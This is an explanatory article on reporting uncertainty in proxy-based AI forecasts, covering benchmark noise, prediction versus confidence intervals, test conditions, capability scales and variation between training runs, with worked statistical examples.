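# Reporting uncertainty in proxy-based forecasts of AI capabilities and harms

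## Proxy-based forecasts and the parts of their uncertainty

A proxy is a measurement used to predict a target that is harder to measure or comes later. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence rely on proxies. For example, researchers run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and readers take the score as a sign of what the model could do in an office or what a malicious person could do with its help. Such a forecast has several sources of uncertainty, and the error bar on a chart often covers only one of them.

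One proxy for a model's success in real software work is its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from real open-source projects. The model writes a change to the code, and automated tests decide whether the change passes. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project's code) review 296 AI-written changes. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, even after METR adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. The AI agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR treats the gap as a warning against assuming that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of real issues, and does not claim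 that it shows a limit on what the agents can do.

In the harm case, the proxy is a score on a biology test and the target is uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's success at a task over what they achieve without it. Leading models outscore experts on several biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With only nine completions, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the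 trial did not rule out a doubling of the completion rate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result for tests at a computer, where access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The same measurement can be the target of one forecast and a proxy in another. The laboratory trial is the target when a test score is used to predict its result, but it is a proxy when the concern is an actual attack. Volunteers with an equipped laboratory and a study-provided laptop differ from attackers in many ways.

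### Why forecasters use proxies

The most obvious reason to use a proxy is cost. Running a single model on a benchmark for agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps, can take days and cost thousands of dollars. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimated that one SWE-bench Verified task costs about $1.19 with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, while one question from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, costs less than a cent. Its method predicts agent scores from a small set of cheap questions, for under 1% of the cost of the full evaluation.

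Trials with people are slower still. Hong and colleagues needed 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and their results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Other measurements are too dangerous to make. Participants in that trial produced an adeno-associated virus, a common laboratory tool, because it would have been irresponsible to ask novices to make a pathogen.

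Some forecasts concern models that do not exist yet. Developers want warning of a dangerous capability before they train the model that has it, so that they can prepare safeguards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed such anticipation as its own research field and defined predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety, for present and future AI systems. In one of its examples, a company wants to know how a hypothetical language model would perform, given only its size, training data and computing budget. Another example compares six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of trips. For some of them, the winding of the road or the density of the fog explains nearly all the failures, while for others the failures follow no simple pattern. With the first kind of system, a passenger who knows the road and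 fog conditions can predict the outcome of a particular trip much more accurately than from the average alone.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks by the abilities they demand and builds matching ability profiles for 15 language models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same work, reports that the resulting predictions on new tasks are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. Forecasting is harder for a model that nobody has trained, because researchers cannot test it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that evaluators can reliably forecast such a model's specific capabilities. Evaluators usually plan to watch for precursor skills, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett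 and Thiergart object that the two may appear at the same time, for instance when a single advance causes both.

### The three steps and the error at each

In every proxy-based forecast, someone measures the proxy, fits a relation between the proxy and the target (or a trend over time), and applies the result to the target.

Measurement error is the gap between a proxy's measured value and the value that unlimited, faultless measurement would give. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so luck affects the score, as does the setup. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists three parts of the setup that matter: the prompt, the amount of computation the model may use, and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in steps. Barnett and Thiergart cite an extreme case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities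 (a common class of software flaw) in one security benchmark, then 71% on a single attempt with a better scaffold. Scores can also be too high, since a model may have memorised answers that leaked into its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this problem among the reasons benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance.

Fitting adds parameter uncertainty, because the forecaster estimates the line's slope and height from a limited number of AI models. It also adds model-form uncertainty, because the line may have the wrong shape or rest on the wrong assumptions. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example of model-form uncertainty, using 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them stand-ins for paid professional work or work with tools. Zhu hid one of those four at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. Under linear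 methods, a three-number summary of each model predicted the hidden scores better than a single general index did. Under methods based on decision trees, the single index predicted them better. The linear methods fitted these data best, but a forecaster who had started with trees would have concluded that one number describes a model's ability better than three.

Even a line with the right shape and slope will miss individual models. Two systems with the same test score can differ in how well they do the real work. These differences are the remaining variation, and better measurement would not remove them. Song and colleagues measured their method's errors on single models by leaving out each of 14 models in turn and predicting its agent score from a fit to the rest. The predictions were off by less than 4 points on average. That figure includes differences between individual models, which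 an error bar on the fitted line would leave out. However, it comes from only 14 models, and the agent score is itself a benchmark result.

Forecasters usually have the least data for the step from the proxy result to the target. As Barnett and Thiergart note, a model that answers 60% of the questions in a test set will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real-world tasks are not drawn from test sets. They are underspecified and arise in open-ended settings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that developers can optimise for any task specified precisely enough to be in a benchmark. Scores can then rise without models becoming more useful, in which case a relation fitted on last year's models no longer holds.

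Both of the opening cases went wrong at this step. METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests, and the novices in the laboratory gained little from models with excellent test scores. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) found from the participants' transcripts that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the need for hands-on skill, which no text can teach, may not fully explain the laboratory result. Errors in the other direction are also possible, because a determined user may get more out of a model than the evaluators did. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) sensibly accepts a simple measure for rankings and forecasts in a domain where somebody has shown that it predicts results, but requires evidence from the work itself for wider claims about competence.

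### The average model and the next model

Statisticians have long distinguished uncertainty about where a trend line runs from uncertainty about where the next point will fall, but trend charts tend to merge the two.

The standard error describes how far an estimate, such as the slope of the fitted line, would typically move if someone repeated the study with a fresh sample. For a simple average, it equals the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* stresses that with a large sample the standard error becomes tiny even if the individual values vary a great deal. A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as an average or a slope. At the 95% level, the method used to calculate the interval captures that quantity in 95% of repeated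 samples. A prediction interval gives a range for one new case, so it has to allow for the scatter of single cases as well as error in the fit.

For a straight line the difference comes down to one term:

variance for a new case = s² × (1 + 1/n + (x − mean of x)² / Sxx)

Here n is the number of models used to fit the line, and x is the new model's test score. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the n test scores from their mean, and s is the typical scatter of the target scores around the line. The term 1/n reflects error in the height of the line. The last term reflects error in its slope, which matters more the further x is from the mean test score. Without the leading 1, the formula gives the variance for the average target score of all models with test score x. In either case, the 95% range extends about twice the square root of the variance on each side of the predicted value,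 and the exact multiplier depends on n.

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains the 1 in the prediction interval formula with an example about skin cancer deaths. Suppose we knew that the average death rate at 40 degrees north was exactly 150 per 10 million people, and that the rates of individual towns varied around it with a standard deviation of 20. Our best range for one town at that latitude would still be 110 to 190, because knowing the average does not reduce the variation between towns. With more data, the width of a confidence interval therefore shrinks towards zero, but a prediction interval can't become narrower than this variation allows.

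To illustrate this with invented numbers for AI, suppose that 25 models have taken a cheap test of 280 questions, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each model has also taken an expensive trial of 100 realistic tasks. A straight line relates trial score to test score, and the trial scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 8 points. For a model with the average test score, the line predicts a trial score of 50%.

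At that point, the standard error of the line is 8/√25, or 1.6 points. The multiplier for 25 models is 2.07, so the range for the line is ±3.3 points. For the next model, the variance is 64 × 1.04, which gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a range of ±16.9 points. Thirty points further up the test scale, the slope term adds 900/2,400, or 0.375, inside the bracket, which widens both ranges.

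| Test score | 95% range for the average of such models | 95% range for the next model's trial score |
|---|---|---|
| At the average | ±3.3 points | ±16.9 points |
| 30 points above the average | ±10.7 points | ±19.7 points |

A narrow band around a trend line is not a forecast for the next model. If a chart of these data showed only the ±3.3-point band, a reader might expect the next average-scoring model to land between 47% and 53% in the trial, but about seven in ten such models would land outside that range.

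Even the wider ranges depend on several conditions. Trial scores must fall between 0 and 100%, so real work would use a curve bounded at both ends instead of a straight line. The errors must also be independent, which is doubtful when several models come from one developer, and roughly normal, which matters more for a prediction interval than for a confidence interval. Penn State also limits the formula to values of x within the range of the data, and forecasts about the most capable models often fall outside that range. For example, a test score three standard deviations above the mean is probably higher than the scores of all 25 models, and the ±19.7 holds there only if the line continues straight.

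Even trained readers confuse the two ranges. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues showed medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty the same findings in different charts. Those who saw only the precision of the average overestimated a treatment's effect, and charts that also showed the spread of individual outcomes led to more accurate answers. Published AI results seldom help readers tell the ranges apart. METR states that the intervals on its trend lines for code review cover only uncertainty in the pass rates of the models it sampled, so they leave out how far a new model might fall from the line. Many benchmark papers give no range. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues (2025), in which 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

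Two further terms sort uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process, and many writers call it irreducible, though others dispute the word. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. University of Texas at Austin's *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed* similarly divides the formula into variability (the scatter of single cases) and uncertainty (the error in the line), and notes that variability is typically larger. In the invented example, it is 25 times as large at the average test score. Not all 8 points of scatter are due to chance, however, because they combine luck on a finite test and a finite trial with real differences between models.

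## Error in measuring the proxy

Part of the 8 points of scatter in the invented example is measurement error. The standard error formulas cover random variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers. Test conditions, and faults such as leaked questions and wrong answer keys, can shift a score by more than the width of the error bar, but the formulas leave them out.

### Luck in the questions and the answers

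A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this luck from luck in the choice of questions, using the law of total variance:

total variance = Var_x(E[score | x]) + E_x(Var[score | x])

Here x is a question, and Wang calls Var_x(E[score | x]) data noise. It arises because some questions are harder for the model than others, so the model's average score would change if the test contained different questions. E_x(Var[score | x]) is prediction noise, the variation in the model's score when it answers the same question again. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the total variance per question is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so a score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points.

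*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Averaging several answers to each question shrinks only the prediction variance. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and six reduce it by five-ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Evaluators need more questions to reduce the rest.

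Evaluators often run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the results as its uncertainty. Every run uses the same questions, so the spread excludes data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions. In Wang's example, a test has 100 true-or-false questions, and model A always gets the same 50 right while model B always gets the same 52 right. Reruns would show no spread, but a different set of 100 equally good questions would typically move either score by about 5, so B's lead is very weak evidence that it is the better model. Wang criticises the published error bars of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for leaving out data noise. Reruns are enough only when no other questions matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public. Forecasts concern other tasks, so their uncertainty should include both data noise and the variation between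 reruns.

Miller advises against removing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At zero temperature, the model in a true-or-false version of his example is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the others. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance to 1/4, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce the total variance. Wang measured a similar effect on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

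### Comparing models on the same questions

A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. If both models take the same test, we can subtract their scores question by question, and the shared difficulty cancels out:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

This is a paired comparison. Wang shows the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

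| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed at the 5% significance level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeats | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over repeats | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps this much because prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in a paired comparison. Wang found this pattern across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. Wang studied only tests of correctness and made no adjustment for related questions. The pattern also depends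 on temperature. For a single model's score, variation in question difficulty does not cancel, so data noise can be larger than prediction noise.

If each model has answered each question only once, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For models that solve about half of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, that is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be luck.

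Using the same questions for every model matters for forecasts too. Suppose all the models used to fit a relation were scored on the same test, and its questions happened to be easy. Their scores would all be too high by a similar amount, which would shift the fitted line sideways without adding much scatter. Predictions for a new model would hardly change if it was scored on the same test, but they would be off if it was scored on a different one.

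### Related questions and small tests

The usual standard error is correct only if the questions are independent. In the reading test DROP, several questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the covariances between questions in the same group. For Anthropic's models on DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, or 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

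When a test has m questions per group and a correlation of ρ within groups, the variance of its score grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation was 0.74, so the variance factor was 7.7, and the 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. The ordinary 95% intervals were as wide as with 100 templates and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

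Qiu tested GSM-Symbolic with a single small model, and other benchmarks lose less information to correlated results. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 code projects, but the correlation within a project is only about 0.04, so forty tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Corrections for clustering can fail when a test has few groups. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole groups, the intervals had 85% coverage with ten templates and 0% when all the tasks came from one code project, since such a test holds no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead takes the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, the results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one.

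Small tests cause a separate problem because the usual interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which requires a large number of questions, n. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. This shortfall is small compared with the effect of clustering, and they agree that the formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

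The usual formula for the margin of error fails badly near 0% and 100%. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test of some dangerous skill, the formula gives 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval, which runs from 0% to 16% here at the 95% level. A 95% credible interval that starts from a uniform prior also ends at 16%. For small tests with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should in their simulations.

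### Test conditions

The questions in a run usually share the same prompt, software and grader, so adding questions doesn't reduce an error from any of these.

Evaluators seldom use identical conditions, even for simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists four public versions of the code for running GPQA Diamond, with different prompts and default temperatures. Epoch AI varied these settings for one open model and obtained scores from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so chance could explain the whole range.

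The scaffold matters more. Epoch AI found that changing it on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold shifted one model's score on *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of the models changed too, with GPT-4o falling from a tie with Claude Sonnet to last place. However, each combination of model and scaffold attempted only 15 tasks, once each, so a change of 0.267 amounts to four tasks and may be partly luck.

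The computing resources available to an agent can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared six resource settings for Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same Claude model and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could shut down an agent's workspace, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. Most of the tasks that failed this way would probably have failed anyway. The score rose mainly once agents had over three times the recommended resources, which let them install large software packages and run heavier programs. A test with generous limits therefore measures a partly different skill from one with strict limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have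 documented and matched the resource settings.

Grading adds further error. Software that extracts a model's final answer can give different scores to identical text, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns. Other benchmarks use a second AI model as the grader. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) studied AI grading of about 570 student exams in computer science. One small model's marks were on average 1.78 points too low, but 3.30 points too high when the researchers removed the reference solution from its instructions. A grader with such a bias would shift a benchmark score in the same direction on every run.

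### Errors that push in one direction

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If evaluators do it poorly, the score will be too low, and repeating the test in the same way will not correct the error. Evaluators therefore often treat a score as a lower bound on capability.

One common cause of error is a tight limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute, with limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt instead of a typical 64,000. Scores on this test, hard mathematics problems and cybersecurity tasks kept rising well beyond the usual limits. Newer models generally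 reached higher scores with the extra tokens. If fixed limits lower the scores of newer models more than those of older ones, a trend fitted to those scores will rise too slowly.

How much of the gain would carry over to real use depends on the feedback available. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. A hacker can usually see whether an intrusion has worked, but someone asking for medical advice may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. The researchers therefore also ran most of the benchmarks without feedback. They describe their methods as deliberately simple, so even the higher scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

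Leaked questions raise a model's score, so the score is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions and would solve half of the others, it scores 55% instead of 50%. Agents with web access can also look up answers during the test. Epoch AI notes that they may find the original dataset, or a site that has copied parts of it, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

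Errors in an answer key usually lower the score, because the grader rejects correct answers. In its list of included benchmarks, Epoch AI gives error rates for the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, of 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4, the hardest set. A perfect model would have scored about 60% on Tier 4. Epoch AI corrects for this by dividing by the highest possible score, so a raw score of 30% becomes 50%. This correction is accurate only if models never match a wrong answer in the key, and nobody can apply it until the errors are found.

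These faults can partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to. Someone who knows only the score and the number of questions cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low.

### From a score error to a capability error

Forecasters usually care about the ability behind a score. Scores cannot rise above 100%, but ability can keep growing, so the same gain in score can represent a small or a large gain in ability. A common assumption is that the two follow a logistic curve:

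p = 1/(1 + e^(−c))

Here p is the expected score and c is the model's capability relative to the difficulty of the test. Solving for c gives the logit of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and 95% has a logit of 2.94.

A small score error divided by the slope of the curve gives the capability error. At a score of p, the slope is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. The table shows the result for a test with 625 independent questions.

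| Score | Standard error of the score | Slope | Standard error of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 0.25 | 0.08 logits |
| 80% | 1.6 points | 0.16 | 0.10 logits |
| 95% | 0.9 points | 0.0475 | 0.18 logits |
| 99% | 0.4 points | 0.0099 | 0.40 logits |

As the score approaches 100%, its error bar gets shorter while the uncertainty about capability grows. At 100%, the logit is infinite, and the test can only put a lower bound on capability. This problem, called saturation, also occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a weak model and a very weak model both score 0%.

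A benchmark can measure ability only within a limited range. If all its questions are about equally difficult, it distinguishes well between models of similar ability, but only within a narrow range. Spreading the same number of questions over many levels of difficulty widens the range but makes the measurement less precise at each point.

Faults in the test also matter more near saturation. Suppose that 3% of the answer keys are wrong and the grader rejects every correct answer to those questions. A model that scores 95% has solved 98% of the sound questions, and correcting for the fault raises its estimated capability by 0.92 logits, or five standard errors. For a model that scores 50%, the same correction adds only 0.06 logits.

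### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and its central equation adds two quantities to the logistic curve:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A benchmark with a high α_b separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of capability. The researchers estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, by minimizing the squared errors. The models need not all be scored on the same benchmarks. If GPT-4 and a newer model were scored on one benchmark, and that newer model and GPT-5 were scored on a harder one, the newer model's scores link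 GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores and adjusts multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. When a model has scores on a benchmark under several settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This reduces the error from weak elicitation but also favours lucky runs. If two settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average.

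The published error bars have no stated coverage, so a reader can't treat them as 95% intervals. For each model, the researchers changed the estimated capability until the fit to the whole dataset became 5% worse, and drew the bar to that point. The bars therefore show how tightly the data constrain each estimate. The researchers also suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the flat bottom of the curve.

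The equation treats capability as a single number, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges is a simplification. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index can therefore mislead someone who needs to know about one skill.

Capability has no natural unit. The equation gives the same predictions if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all by some number and divide the slopes by it. The researchers therefore had to fix the scale, which they did by giving a reference benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses different numbers for the same models. The choice of scale is harmless, like the choice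 between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because it does not change which of two gains is larger.

The choice of curve matters more. With a logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95% on the same benchmark. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The order of the models would probably change little, but progress that looks steady on one scale could seem to speed up or slow down on the other.

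*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that one extra unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long, using METR's measure of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which looks like linear progress. Measured in time horizons, the same progress is a 7.6-fold increase every year.

I think the objection is strongest against claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, since those depend on the spacing of the scale. It is weaker when a forecaster uses the index only to predict some other result. If the forecaster fits a flexible curve between the index and the target, stretching the scale changes the curve's shape but barely changes the predictions for models within the range of the data. Beyond that range, a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, and the forecasts can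 differ widely.

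## Telling real differences between models from measurement error

The 8 points of scatter in the invented example combine luck in the two tests with remaining variation, meaning the real differences between models with the same test score. A forecaster needs to know the size of each, because longer tests would reduce only the luck.

### Models that differ only by chance

Training a language model involves chance. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values, and the training text comes in random order. Researchers control both with a number called the random seed, so they can train models with the same size, data and method but different seeds.

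Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that such models can differ completely. In one experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer throughout the training data and the ordinary test, so a model could score about 100% on that test with either. The researchers then used a harder test in which only the correct rule worked.

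The researchers trained 80 models on each mix of training data. Each mix included sentences that the models only had to copy, and the mixes differed in how many of these had a structure that favours the correct rule rather than the cruder one. When 90% favoured the correct rule, most of the six-layer models scored 100% on the harder test, but some scored 0%. Even when all of them favoured it, some models still learned the cruder rule. These models could not be identified from their scores on the ordinary test.

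Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in arithmetic. They trained 200 models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster. The researchers also trained 250 models per size to count from one number to another, and again found two clusters at some sizes.

### Why steady progress can look like a jump

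As the addition models grew, the share that scored above 20% and the average score of that group both mostly rose gradually. But the most common score jumped once the high-scoring cluster held more models than the low-scoring one. A chart with one model per size would often show a similar jump, because a single model is most likely to be in the larger cluster.

Suppose the chance of success rises steadily across four increasing model sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. A developer who trains one model at each size still has a 54% chance of seeing a single sudden change from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

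Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two series of counting models. The series with seed 93 improved suddenly with size, while the series with seed 205 improved smoothly. Sharing a seed creates no meaningful connection between models of different sizes, so each series is a set of separate random draws. On the same task, the average score fell and then rose as the models became wider. The dip came from a lower chance of success, while the average among successful models rose throughout.

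When the researchers varied the number of layers, however, the high cluster in the addition task appeared suddenly at three layers, which they interpret as the minimum capacity for learning the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a model of a given size can't learn a skill. If one run in five succeeds, a developer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

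A common objection is that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. One wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong, so steady improvement on each digit can look sudden in the final score. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's loss on its worst digit in each problem, averaged over the problems. A high loss means that the model gave the correct digit a low probability. The two clusters remained at the sizes where the accuracy scores had split. In the counting task, the low cluster was more spread out, and when only a quarter of the models failed, it appeared as a wide bump.

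The researchers also wanted to test larger models, but training many from scratch would have cost too much. They took the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained 80 copies on each of several mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher.

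The split at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). However, the overall training loss of the 80 copies formed one smooth peak, so a forecaster who followed only that loss would have missed the split. Much of the MMLU result concerns answer format, because the copies near 0% failed to give valid multiple-choice answers. This makes it weaker evidence of a deep difference in ability than the grammar result.

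Reporting a mean with an error bar is misleading when the scores from repeated runs fall into two clusters. Suppose that 60% of runs score 90% and the rest score 10%. The mean is 58% and the standard deviation is 39 points. With 80 runs, the standard error is only 4.4 points, so a chart would show a short error bar around 58%, even though no run scores close to that. Two standard deviations on each side of the mean would give a range for the next run of −20% to 136%, which includes impossible scores. Reporting the chance of success and the typical score in each cluster would be more useful.

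Zhao and colleagues did not test full-size frontier models, which would be extremely expensive to train many times. The Qwen copies shared almost all of their original training, so they are an imperfect substitute for models trained separately from the start. Developers can also add training data for a skill that a model lacks, which removed the split in the MMLU experiment but not in the grammar experiment. Broad benchmarks may also hide clusters, because if a score averages many skills and models succeed or fail at each one independently, the scores will form a single peak.

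### How much scores vary between training runs

Even without clusters, scores vary from one training run to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They also tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. For one model of this size, accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints.

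When a benchmark's scores varied a lot across a model's last checkpoints, they also tended to vary a lot between models trained from different starting weights (R² = 0.82) or with the data in different orders (R² = 0.86). Heineman and colleagues therefore measure training noise as the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores divided by their mean. This saves compute because it needs only one training run.

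This shortcut has two weaknesses. If variation between checkpoints correlates highly with variation between seeds, it shows which benchmarks are noisier, but it could still be only half as large on every benchmark. The last checkpoints also come from the same run, so they will probably all fall in the same cluster. If a grammar model has settled on the cruder rule, its last 30 checkpoints may agree closely even though another seed would have produced the correct rule.

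The measure is still useful for judging whether differences between models are larger than noise. Heineman and colleagues compared at least eight open models trained with about as much computation as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of these models, and the noise in OLMo 2's last 30 checkpoints, both as a percentage of the mean score.

| Benchmark | Gap between best and worst | Checkpoint noise | Ratio |
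|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 40.9% | 4.0% | 10.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.0% | 2.4% | 6.6 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 6.4% | 1.4% | 4.7 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.0 |

If eight equally able models varied only by this noise, the best and worst would be about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average. The gap on SocialIQA is smaller than that, so it isn't evidence of a real difference. The gap on Minerva MATH is more than three times what we would expect from noise alone. Models with the same computing budget can therefore differ greatly in mathematics, and a forecast based only on computation would miss those differences.

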